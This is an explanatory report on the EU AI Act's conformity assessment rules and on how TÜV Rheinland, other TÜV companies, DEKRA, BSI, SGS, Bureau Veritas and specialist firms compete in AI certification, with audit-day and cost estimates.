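# TÜV Rheinland and its competitors in the market for third-party AI assurance

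## What AI assessors sell and when the law requires an assessment

Testing, inspection and certification (TIC) companies check whether products, processes and organisations meet specified requirements, and report the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves. TÜV Rheinland, a TIC company based in Cologne, competes with the German companies TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and DEKRA, and with BSI from Britain, SGS from Switzerland and Bureau Veritas from France. The TÜV companies grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers. The industry now inspects lifts, cars and medical devices, and has recently started to sell assessments of artificial intelligence, in competition with specialist AI audit firms.

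This newer business, called AI assurance, consists of assessing an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the result to people who rely on it. EU law will soon require an outside assessment for some AI systems, but not for most. Companies that buy one voluntarily do so to reassure customers or to prepare for the law. A certificate on a vendor's website can come from a required or a voluntary assessment, and readers need to know some terms to tell which.

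Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The maker can do this alone or bring in a third party. Certification is a third party's written statement that the requirements are met. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial for a named activity. In Germany, that body is DAkkS. A notified body is an assessor appointed to carry out assessments required by EU product law. The notifying authority is the national authority in each EU member state that appoints and monitors notified bodies.

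The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, and only these need a conformity assessment. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of "conformity assessment" is narrower than ordinary usage and covers only the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

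### Four different services

The service closest to the TIC companies' traditional business is certifying AI management systems, the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors usually assess these systems against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. They review documents and records and interview staff, and the certificate covers the organisation within a stated scope. The audit and certificate do not establish that any particular model, such as a vendor's fraud detector, is accurate or fair.

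The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does little to establish compliance with the AI Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act, and the EU's own standards programme left it out. A company may still find the certification work useful preparation.

In voluntary testing or certification of a single AI system, the assessor and client agree on criteria, which might include accuracy, robustness to attack or differences in error rates between groups. The assessor then examines one version of the system against those criteria and nothing else, so the organisation usually goes unexamined. That omission is more serious for AI than for a steam boiler. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that a one-time inspection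 of a continuously learning or "black-box" system is inconclusive, because its behaviour may drift or surprise its maker. An assessment therefore also needs to check how the maker deals with such behaviour.

A notified body's assessment under the AI Act covers both the system and the organisation, and it is the only one of the four services that is part of the Act's own procedures. It assesses compliance with the Act's requirements for a stated purpose and does not cover whatever a customer later does with the system. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking, which the provider affixes after a successful assessment, does not protect against product liability.

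Readiness checks and training are the loosest category. In a readiness check, a consultant compares what the client has with what a standard or law requires and lists the gaps. The result goes to the client, so it hardly counts as assurance for anyone else. Training concerns only the people who attend, not the AI system. The legal pressure to buy it has also eased. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff, but since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.

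### Article 43, step by step

Before looking for an assessor, a provider has to know whether its AI system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is never exempt.

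Article 43 then assigns the procedure.

1. Its first paragraph deals with biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation of people by biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control under Annex VI and a notified body under Annex VII. Otherwise Annex VII is compulsory. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes clear that applying part of a standard is not enough.
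2. The remaining seven areas of Annex III, among them education, employment and law enforcement, go through internal control. No notified body takes part, whether or not standards exist.
3. AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III takes the product procedure.
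4. A substantial modification means a new assessment. This is a change that the provider had not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and nobody from outside reviews either before the product goes on sale. The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* is much more demanding. A notified body examines the provider's quality system for designing, developing and testing AI, as well as the technical documentation of the AI system itself. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. It also keeps the approved quality system under surveillance afterwards, which does not happen under internal control.

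### Three products under these rules

Software that compares faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned visitors meets the Act's definition of remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, against a database. The company selling it needs a notified body unless standards covering the requirements exist and the company has applied them fully. If it sells the same product for police use, a market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules for products on the market) replaces the notified body, so no TIC company can earn the fee. The Act's high-risk list excludes software that merely unlocks a phone, because it makes a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be.

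The AI Office can be responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment when a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model or puts it into a very large online platform. Private assessors still do the work, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to entrust it to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

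A tool that screens CVs falls under employment in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Scoring individuals on their work history is profiling, so the tool stays high-risk even if the vendor calls ranking applicants a preparatory task. It still goes through internal control, which means the vendor assesses it. The vendor can also commission a bias test or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a careful employer might reasonably ask for one, but neither replaces the vendor's own assessment. Buyers should be suspicious if such a tool is described as "certified under the EU AI Act", since Article 43 contains no notified-body procedure for it.

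Whether medical AI needs a third-party assessment depends on the device's class. Software that marks suspected tumours on scans, for example, already needs a notified body if it falls in class IIa or higher under the Medical Devices Regulation, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The maker of an ordinary class I device can assess it alone, so the product route does not make its AI high-risk. Compulsory assessments of medical AI therefore go mainly to assessors that already hold a medical-device appointment.

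### Gaps in the product procedures

Assessment procedures for regulated products vary widely. Jacobs and colleagues, four DAkkS employees writing in their own names, say that nobody had previously mapped them all for the AI Act. Their table shows which procedures the law allows for each product category and numbers the alternatives where a manufacturer has a choice. Most EU product laws draw on a common set of eight modules, lettered A to H. Module A is the manufacturer's own production control, and module H is full quality assurance. All eight modules appear in the table.

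They did not often find anything resembling Annex VII. The closest variant, H1, appears only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Elsewhere, manufacturers can often combine modules B and C, under which an assessor examines a specimen and the manufacturer itself declares that production conforms to it. Nobody has to audit the quality system. That may be fine for a physical component that doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but it leaves a real gap for an AI system that grows more biased through feedback from its own users. The Act as passed in 2024 permitted this gap.

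The other problem is how the AI Act classifies products as high-risk. Because it follows each product law's rules on which products need third-party assessment, adding AI to a product does not by itself make the product high-risk, even where the AI creates a new danger. The worst case is custom-made medical devices, which the Medical Devices Regulation exempts from third-party assessment, apart from class III implants, even when they belong to a class that normally needs it. For example, custom-made software that informs decisions on which a patient's life may depend can avoid the notified body and therefore all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, who give this example, think the legislator probably did not intend this.

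Their paper also warns about the Digital Omnibus, then only a Commission proposal. The proposal would have closed the first gap by adding a quality-system audit to all the product procedures. But it would also have deleted the sentence requiring checks of the AI system's technical documentation. If a manufacturer used module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, an assessor could then have audited the organisation without assessing the AI.

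The final law, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, keeps the documentation checks, including the notified body's power to test, and adds the quality-system audit and later surveillance from Annex VII. On this point it is better than either the original Act or the proposal, but it does not close the gap for custom-made medical devices.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles and aircraft and where Article 43 does not apply. The Commission must instead write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation separately requires third-party assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, but it lets manufacturers choose modules B and C, and the Omnibus does not change that. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's duty to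 run a quality system. It is less clear whether anyone will have to audit that system, so the gap that the DAkkS employees described may well remain for machines.

### The new dates and the missing standards

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and vendors can keep selling new units of the same model without certification. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Vendors with finished products therefore have a reason to launch early, and not every existing system will need an assessment when the obligations take effect.

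The legislators justified the delay mainly by a lack of standards. Harmonised standards are European standards drafted at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, those who follow it are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures", including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

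One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has taken legal effect. It was already available when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable, after the Commission's decision was published in the Official Journal. The other standards, including drafts on risk management and on a framework for conformity assessment, were still in development later that month. According to the German engineering association VDE, the framework would set out assessment phases and the evidence needed for each requirement. Until it is finished, notified bodies will have more room to differ in how they work.

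The standards give assessors something definite to test against, which probably helps TIC companies sell voluntary certificates. But they also let some providers avoid compulsory third-party assessment. Once standards cover all the technical requirements, the maker of the stadium software can apply them in full and choose internal control instead of hiring a notified body. Some product laws, including those on toys and certain boats, give manufacturers that follow harmonised standards a similar option. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they put high-risk AI in such a product, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements.

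EN 18286 does not give providers either way of avoiding a notified body. It covers the provider's duty under Article 17 to have a quality system, but both ways depend on standards for the AI system itself. If the rules applied today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need an outside assessment. How many will still need or choose one in December 2027 depends largely on whether the remaining standards are ready by then and how many providers prefer a notified body's certificate even when they have a choice. Medical devices are a steadier source of work. In the cross table by Jacobs and colleagues, the ordinary class IIa, IIb and III devices have no standards-based way to avoid the notified body, so finished AI standards would make those assessments more predictable without making them optional.

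## How TÜV Rheinland compares with its competitors

TÜV Rheinland tests and certifies medical devices, so it already deals with some of the manufacturers whose AI will need an outside assessment. According to TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026), the group began certifying AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 only in mid-2025, and by April 2026 it had issued its first certificates to companies in Italy, Japan and Mexico.

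TÜV Rheinland has made only a small start in AI certification for a company of its size. Group revenue rose 9.7% in 2025 to €2.98 billion, 55.1% of it from outside Germany. By June 2026 the group had about 29,210 employees, according to TÜV Rheinland. Demand was especially strong for testing electrical products and solar modules, and the results include no separate figure for AI. The group's annual report, *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026), places the certification of management systems in the smallest of four business streams, together with training, occupational health and consulting. That stream brought in 19.7% of revenue, and AI certificates are probably a tiny fraction of that.

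The operating company, TÜV Rheinland AG, is part of a group that also includes a foundation and a registered association, TÜV Rheinland Berlin Brandenburg Pfalz e.V. The company has stated that it aims to stay independent as one of its goals for 2030. It grows partly by buying other firms, and bought 23 between 2022 and 2025 and four more in the first three months of 2026. The latest four work in occupational safety, wind energy, product testing and technical consulting, not in AI.

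### TÜV Rheinland's AI services and accreditations

TÜV Rheinland's main service is ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its *Why ISO/IEC 42001 matters for your organization* describes a process that starts with a pre-audit of the client's existing arrangements and lets companies build on certificates they already hold for information security and privacy. Its reference customers include Trully, a Mexican company that detects financial fraud.

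Training is TÜV Rheinland's other established line of business. According to its *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (November 2025), the company offers about 50 AI courses, and the most popular include those for AI coordinators and those on compliance with the AI Act. The EU has since softened the duty to train staff, so demand for the AI Act courses may have weakened.

The company's accreditation is clearest in Japan. Its subsidiary there has been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the Japanese accreditor ISMS-AC since 14 January 2026, and TÜV Rheinland (2026) says the subsidiary was the first certification body in the country to obtain this accreditation. But about six weeks before the accreditation took effect, TÜV Rheinland (2025) announced that the subsidiary had issued a certificate to the IT services group NTT DATA. TÜV Rheinland may since have reissued that certificate under the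 accreditation. Anyone relying on an early certificate can check whether it carries an accreditor's mark.

The subsidiary's first two certificates are narrow in scope. NTT DATA's covers the development and provision of one product, a generative AI assistant called LITRON. The second, issued to the IT company Uniadex, covers one internal chat application, according to TÜV Rheinland (2026). Uniadex says it plans to widen the scope. Until it does, customers can't use the certificate to judge how the company manages its other AI.

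Neither the results announcement nor the sales page names an accreditor for the German company, or for the certificates in Italy and Mexico. DAkkS may have accredited the German company, but a German buyer should not infer this from the Japanese announcement, because accreditation applies to a particular legal entity. The buyer should ask which TÜV Rheinland company will sign the certificate and who has accredited that company.

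### The joint TÜV programme

The TÜV companies also intend to start certifying individual AI systems in 2027, using shared criteria. Their trade association, TÜV-Verband, first announced this in September 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. The heads of the companies launched the programme in Berlin on 26 November, according to the association's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The criteria come from TÜV AI.Lab, a company set up in 2023 in which TÜV Rheinland holds a stake.

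Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certificates that clients can choose independently, depending on the use and its risks:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- **AI Risk Coverage** deals with the risks of a particular use. Assessors examine documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits those risks.
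- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs. The name is unfortunate, since the industry uses the same words for the whole business.

Only the description of AI Assurance mentions technical tests of the system. A vendor with an AI Risk Coverage certificate may have excellent procedures, but a customer who wants measured performance needs other evidence. "TÜV-certified AI" therefore means little unless the vendor says which certificate it holds.

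The programme's three pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. The TÜV companies intend to use what they learned in the final criteria, so it is too early to judge how strict those will be. The police pilot is the most interesting because the AI Act requires no third-party assessment of police AI outside biometrics, so a voluntary certificate may be the only independent check such a system gets.

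The TÜV-Verband refers to the participants collectively as "the TÜV organisations". TÜV Rheinland is clearly involved, since it has a stake in the lab. TÜV SÜD has also worked with the lab on a free online tool that helps companies find their risk class under the AI Act. Clients of TÜV NORD or one of the smaller TÜV companies may want to ask whether it will offer all three certificates.

TÜV AI.Lab also has a political role. In TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the lab and the association call for independent tests of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The TÜV companies could earn money from such tests, but the paper also calls for building up the expertise to carry them out, which suggests that much of it does not exist yet.

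### What still separates the TÜV companies

If the joint programme works as intended, an AI Core Check from TÜV Rheinland should mean the same as one from any other participant. Clients would then choose by price, waiting time and the assessors' knowledge of their industry, much as German drivers can take the same roadworthiness test at TÜV or DEKRA. That makes it harder for TÜV Rheinland to stand out through the programme, but customers will probably recognise a common certificate more easily than several separate ones, and the companies can share the cost of developing it.

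They have kept their separate products, though. TÜV SÜD, which has about 30,000 employees and is roughly as large as TÜV Rheinland, has its own mark for low-risk AI. According to the trade fair Valve World Expo, the first uses include software that controls automatic sliding doors to save energy, and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and factories. The test programme depends on the application and can cover energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety. Since AI Core Check is also for systems outside the high-risk category, TÜV SÜD could soon be selling two certificates for much the same purpose.

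TÜV SÜD also sells an Attestation of Conformity to manufacturers preparing for the AI Act. According to TÜV SÜD, the attestation confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so readers need to check which ones it covers. It does not replace the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity or entitle anyone to use the CE marking. It could still help a manufacturer prepare for a later assessment by a notified body.

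TÜV SÜD offers both advice and certification for ISO/IEC 42001 through a Siemens sales page, *ISO 42001*, which names no accreditor. In January 2024 it also launched AI Procured, a venture in Singapore that serves companies buying AI products, whereas most AI assurance serves the seller. AI Procured vets products for these buyers and then monitors them in use (TÜV SÜD, 2024).

TÜV NORD has concentrated on accreditation. It holds two accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, one from UKAS in Britain and one from RvA in the Netherlands, which the two bodies presented on 30 January 2026. It plans to use them to certify companies worldwide. A client that wants an accredited certificate now can determine TÜV NORD's accreditation status more easily than that of TÜV Rheinland's German company.

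The certificate hardly differs between assessors. In TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a first audit determines whether the organisation is ready, and a second examines whether its AI management system works in practice. A separate reviewer then takes part in the decision. Surveillance audits follow, and recertification is due after three years. SGS's German brochure (2024) describes the same two audits and regular surveillance visits. Because assessors apply the same standard in nearly the same steps, they can distinguish themselves mainly by their auditors, price and accreditation.

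Smaller companies also have TÜV in their names, so the letters "TÜV" on a product do not by themselves identify the company or the test behind them. TÜV Saarland, for example, has its own seal for AI applications, with test requirements based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. According to TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), the application must be an AI system, must not fall under a prohibited practice, and must meet further requirements on transparency.

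### DEKRA, BSI, SGS and Bureau Veritas

DEKRA and BSI have gone furthest towards entering the market for compulsory assessments. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that RvA had accredited it under the AI Act for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced that RvA had accredited it for the same three kinds of system. BSI's accreditation is temporary, and its announcement gives no expiry date.

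If TÜV Rheinland has no such accreditation, DEKRA and BSI have a head start in compulsory assessments, though it may not earn them much soon. Accreditation alone does not make them notified bodies, and the EU has since postponed the August 2026 deadline that DEKRA urged manufacturers to meet. If the finished standards let most providers choose internal control, the market DEKRA and BSI have prepared for will be small, although the experience should also help them with voluntary assessments.

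DEKRA's AI work fits its wider strategy, which targeted three fields for investment in 2025: "Digital Trust", mobility and sustainability. Its US subsidiary can also certify against ISO/IEC 42001, under an accreditation from the American body ANAB that DEKRA (2025) announced in November. The subsidiary sells readiness checks and can combine the AI audit with audits for information security, privacy or quality.

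BSI has the broadest offer of the companies compared here. It holds accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from both RvA and UKAS, and its AI Performance service tests algorithms and datasets to see whether a system works as intended in real conditions, which a management-system certificate does not cover. BSI was also seeking appointment as a notified body so that it could offer combined certification, according to its statement *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (ITWeb, 2025). It is also Britain's national standards body and represents the country at ISO, one of the two organisations that published ISO/IEC 42001.

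SGS and Bureau Veritas compete mainly on management systems. SGS sells training, a gap analysis, the audits and the certificate as one sequence. According to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), Bureau Veritas is accredited by the Italian body Accredia and helps clients integrate the AI standard with other management systems. Either is a plausible choice for a multinational that already uses it for other audits. BSI and TÜV SÜD have more specific services for a company that wants its model tested.

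In the table, "none named" means that the announcements and sales pages discussed above name none. The company may still have one.

| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation and accreditor | AI Act accreditation | Own AI mark or test | Distinctive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland | Japanese subsidiary: ISMS-AC; German company: none named | None named | Joint TÜV certificates from 2027 | Large training business; more than half of revenue from abroad |
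| TÜV SÜD | None named | None named | Mark for low-risk AI; Attestation of Conformity | Voluntary product assessments, including for companies preparing for the AI Act |
| TÜV NORD | UKAS (Britain) and RvA (Netherlands) | None named | None named | Accredited management-system certificates worldwide |
| DEKRA | US subsidiary: ANAB | RvA, for three kinds of biometric system | None named | Early entry into compulsory assessments; investment in "Digital Trust" |
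| BSI | RvA and UKAS | RvA, temporary, for the same three kinds | AI Performance: tests of algorithms and datasets | Management-system certificates, legal assessments and testing from one company |
| SGS | None named | None named | None named | Training, gap analysis and audit in one sequence |
| Bureau Veritas | Accredia (Italy) | None named | None named | AI audits integrated with other management systems |

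The German companies have often gone abroad for accreditation. TÜV NORD went to Britain and the Netherlands, and DEKRA to the Netherlands and the United States. ANAB accredited DQS, a certification company based in Frankfurt, for ISO/IEC 42001, as DQS (2026) announced in February. International groups may apply where a subsidiary already does the work or where they expect the most customers, so these choices do not show that DAkkS turned anyone away.

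### Who was first?

Several of these companies advertise that they were the first to obtain an accreditation. BSI has the best evidence, because the accreditor, UKAS, confirms that BSI was the first certification body it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. But BSI (2025) says it was the first in the world "accredited by" UKAS, and a hurried reader could take that to mean the first accredited anywhere. BSI (2024) had already announced its accreditation for the same standard from another accreditor, RvA, almost a year earlier.

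The Norwegian company DNV also has an accreditation from RvA and says more cautiously that it was "one of the first". DEKRA's claim to be first under the AI Act is consistent with the dates of the two announcements, but a company can announce an accreditation well after receiving it, so RvA's register would be better evidence. Likewise, ISMS-AC's register would be better evidence of whether TÜV Rheinland's claim in Japan is correct. The order should matter little to a buyer, because a two-week lead is not evidence that the auditors are good, and a competitor that came later may now have the wider accreditation.

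### Specialist firms

TIC companies also compete with technical testing companies that specialise in software. These companies attack a model or measure how it performs, often as an extension of cybersecurity work. The American security firm Coalfire is a direct competitor because ANAB has accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, as it has DEKRA's US subsidiary. In June 2025 Coalfire introduced a service that combines the certificate with tests of the client's models (Coalfire, 2025). BSI can offer something similar by adding AI Performance to a management-system audit. A client that already employs a security firm to test its network may see little reason to hire a TÜV company as well.

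Algorithm auditors usually examine a system's decisions, for example whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. For a vendor of CV-screening software, such an audit may be more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it examines the tool itself. These audits compete with the TIC companies' voluntary product tests. Algorithm auditors have less to offer a customer who only wants a familiar name on the certificate.

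Joint ventures such as TRUSTIFAI try to combine a familiar name with technical knowledge. TÜV AUSTRIA brings certification experience and a name that customers know, while researchers at its co-owners, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz, help to supply the method. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), companies could already have AI systems assessed and certified under the TRUSTIFAI scheme in September 2026, while the German programme was still preparing for regular operation. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) says the audit catalogue covers secure software development, the functional trustworthiness of machine learning, and ethics and data protection. TRUSTIFAI also gives clients who want a voluntary certificate an alternative to the joint programme in which TÜV Rheinland has invested.

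Specialists can also work for TIC companies without setting up a joint company. Article 33 of the AI Act allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, but the notified body remains fully responsible for them. A notified body with too few machine-learning experts could hire a specialist to do the technical testing. The specialist would not need to be a notified body itself, and its name might not appear on the certificate.

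## What an assessment costs and how large the market is

The price of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is mainly the number of audit days multiplied by the certifier's day rate. Certifiers set their own rates, but ISO/IEC 42006 largely determines the number of days. ISO published this standard in July 2025 for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Two quotations for the same company should therefore include a similar number of audit days, and a buyer can estimate the number of days before asking for a price.

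### Counting the audit days

Annex A of the standard contains the method and Annex B some examples. Both appear in JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a draft Japanese edition that leaves the technical content unchanged. The certifier starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, which may be far smaller than the workforce. It then looks at the client's role. A producer, which develops AI, needs more days than a provider or a user of AI, and a client with several roles needs the most. These are some of the rows in the table for a first audit:

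| People in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 426–625 | 16.5 days | 11 days | 22 days |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 days | 18.5 days | 37.5 days |

The number of assessment days rises much more slowly than headcount. A producer with 10,000 people working on AI needs less than six times as many days as one with ten.

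Certifiers and their clients can disagree about whom to count. The standard includes contract staff, counts part-timers in proportion to their hours and leaves out external service providers. But Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to include third-party vendors. For a producer with 120 people of its own and 20 at a vendor, following that advice would lengthen the first audit from 12 days to 13. A client that receives a surprisingly high quotation can start by checking whom the certifier counted.

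The certifier must then adjust the number for the client's circumstances. Annex B offers two ways to do this. The first adds days to the basic number, such as one day for each regulatory framework after the first and between half a day and two days for each additional high-risk or sensitive system. It also adds a tenth of a day for each contract with a third party after the first five, and for each control (a specific safeguard, such as a check on data quality) beyond the standard's own list. The second scores the organisation and its AI systems and multiplies the basic number by a factor. The Irish certifier NSAI uses percentage adjustments of this kind and says it explains the calculation to clients before they sign.

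Both methods leave room for judgement. The first, for example, allows two to eight extra days for four additional high-risk systems. Once the certifier has calculated the number of days, however, it may divide them among its auditors but not reduce the total.

The worked examples in Annex B show that company size can have little effect on the length of an audit. A company with 10,500 employees, 427 of them involved in the AI life cycle, uses one AI system to track working hours and efficiency. Its first audit takes 12 days. A medical-device company with five people needs 10.3 days. It both develops and uses AI, works under three regulatory frameworks and has eight outside service providers.

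### The cost of a three-year certificate

Another of the examples, a producer with 125 people and one AI system used in cars, is convenient for estimating a price. The base assessment time is 12 days. A second regulatory framework adds one day and two extra controls add 0.2, for a total of 13.2 days.

The first audit is only part of the cost. The general rules for certifiers, reproduced in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), require surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Each year's surveillance should take about a third as long as the first audit, and recertification at least two-thirds as long as a new first audit would.

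The day rates in the next table are assumptions rather than actual quotes, chosen to show the effect of using a cheap, mid-priced or expensive certifier.

| | Days | At €1,000 | At €1,500 | At €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 13.2 | €13,200 | €19,800 | €26,400 |
| First surveillance audit | 4.4 | €4,400 | €6,600 | €8,800 |
| Second surveillance audit | 4.4 | €4,400 | €6,600 | €8,800 |
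| **Three-year certificate** | **22.0** | **€22,000** | **€33,000** | **€44,000** |
| Recertification, if wanted | 8.8 | €8,800 | €13,200 | €17,600 |

At the middle rate, the certificate costs this company €264 for each person involved in the AI life cycle. By the same calculation, the five-person medical-device company would pay about €25,750, or €5,150 per person. That is a lot for a small company, and its customers may still want evidence about the device itself.

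Travel costs extra, as does any time the auditors need to check that the client has corrected serious faults. The British certifier LRQA normally makes surveillance visits every six months, which is more often than the minimum, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. This doesn't necessarily add audit days, because the one-third guideline covers the whole year, but it probably adds travel. For high-risk AI, the certifier and client must also agree on how the client's own monitoring could trigger an additional audit.

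None of this includes the client's own work, which may well cost more than the certifier's fee. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* warns that audit time excludes the "substantial time" an organisation spends preparing. A company without an existing quality or information-security system may have to set up regular reviews and formal risk management first.

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. At €1,500 a day, the verification estimate would pay for two to five days of an assessor's time, which seems low for an assessment as thorough as Annex VII requires. The estimate also predates the final Act and its standards, so it is a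 poor basis for budgeting if a company needs a notified body.

### What the market estimates count

Published estimates of the market range from about a billion pounds to hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

The largest established market is testing, inspection and certification (TIC), which covers everything from lifts to food. MarketsandMarkets' *SGS, Bureau Veritas, Intertek, and TÜV SÜD Drive Innovation* puts it at $254 billion in 2026 and forecasts growth of 3.8% a year, to $306 billion in 2031. Because the total is so broad, it is a useful guide to the TIC companies' resources but a very poor one to demand for AI assurance.

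MarketsandMarkets' *AI-powered TIC* gives a figure of $33 billion for 2025, rising to $102 billion in 2032, but this combines assessing customers' AI with using AI to do ordinary inspections, for example with cameras that detect corrosion or badly printed labels. The firm does not publish a split. AI-assisted inspection probably accounts for nearly all of the total, given that TÜV Rheinland does not even report its AI certification revenue separately.

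British estimates are more relevant. In a 2024 study for the UK government, the consultancy Frontier Economics counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the UK, only 84 of them specialists. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assurance contributed an estimated £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. This is value added, roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so it is not directly comparable with the revenue figures above. The suppliers also include diversified firms and AI developers, and they sell consulting, training and software tools as well as independent assessment. Nobody seems to have measured independent assessment's share of the £1.01 billion.

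The forecasts are less reliable. In November 2024 the UK government expected the market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. In its 2025 roadmap, according to Karner and colleagues, it said the market could reach £18.8 billion by the same year if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Karner and colleagues also cite a model in which the global market for AI assurance technologies reaches $276 billion by 2030. That is more than the entire TIC industry earns today, so the model must count much more than assessments.

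A better estimate of the certification market would multiply the number of certificates by their price. If certifiers worldwide had 1,000 clients like the 125-person company above, paying the assumed €1,500 a day, they would earn about €11 million a year. That is less than 0.4% of TÜV Rheinland's revenue in 2025. Even with 20,000 such clients, they would earn only about €220 million a year. Certificates for larger companies cost more, but the table of audit days limits how much more. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is therefore likely to stay a small business for a company the size of TÜV Rheinland, unless it leads clients to buy tests, training or compulsory assessments as well.

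### Fixed costs, brand and bundling

A certifier has to pay for accreditation and qualified staff before it sells its first accredited certificate. Finding the staff is probably harder than getting accredited. ISO requires each auditor to have at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year's work related to AI systems, and people with that background can also earn good money building AI. Training them to audit costs little compared with their salaries. BSI's four-day course, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Lead Auditor*, has been on sale for £2,555 plus VAT. The certifier also needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to its clients' turnover, so taking on a few very large clients is expensive for a small firm.

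Large TIC companies can spread these costs over more clients, many of whom already buy audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certifier combine the two audits, so the auditors make one trip to a client they already know. The savings are limited because the combined audit must still cover everything required for AI. The basic audit time for information security is 13 days for 150 people, according to an answer on the website of European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies. An AI producer with 150 people in the AI life cycle needs the same amount of time.

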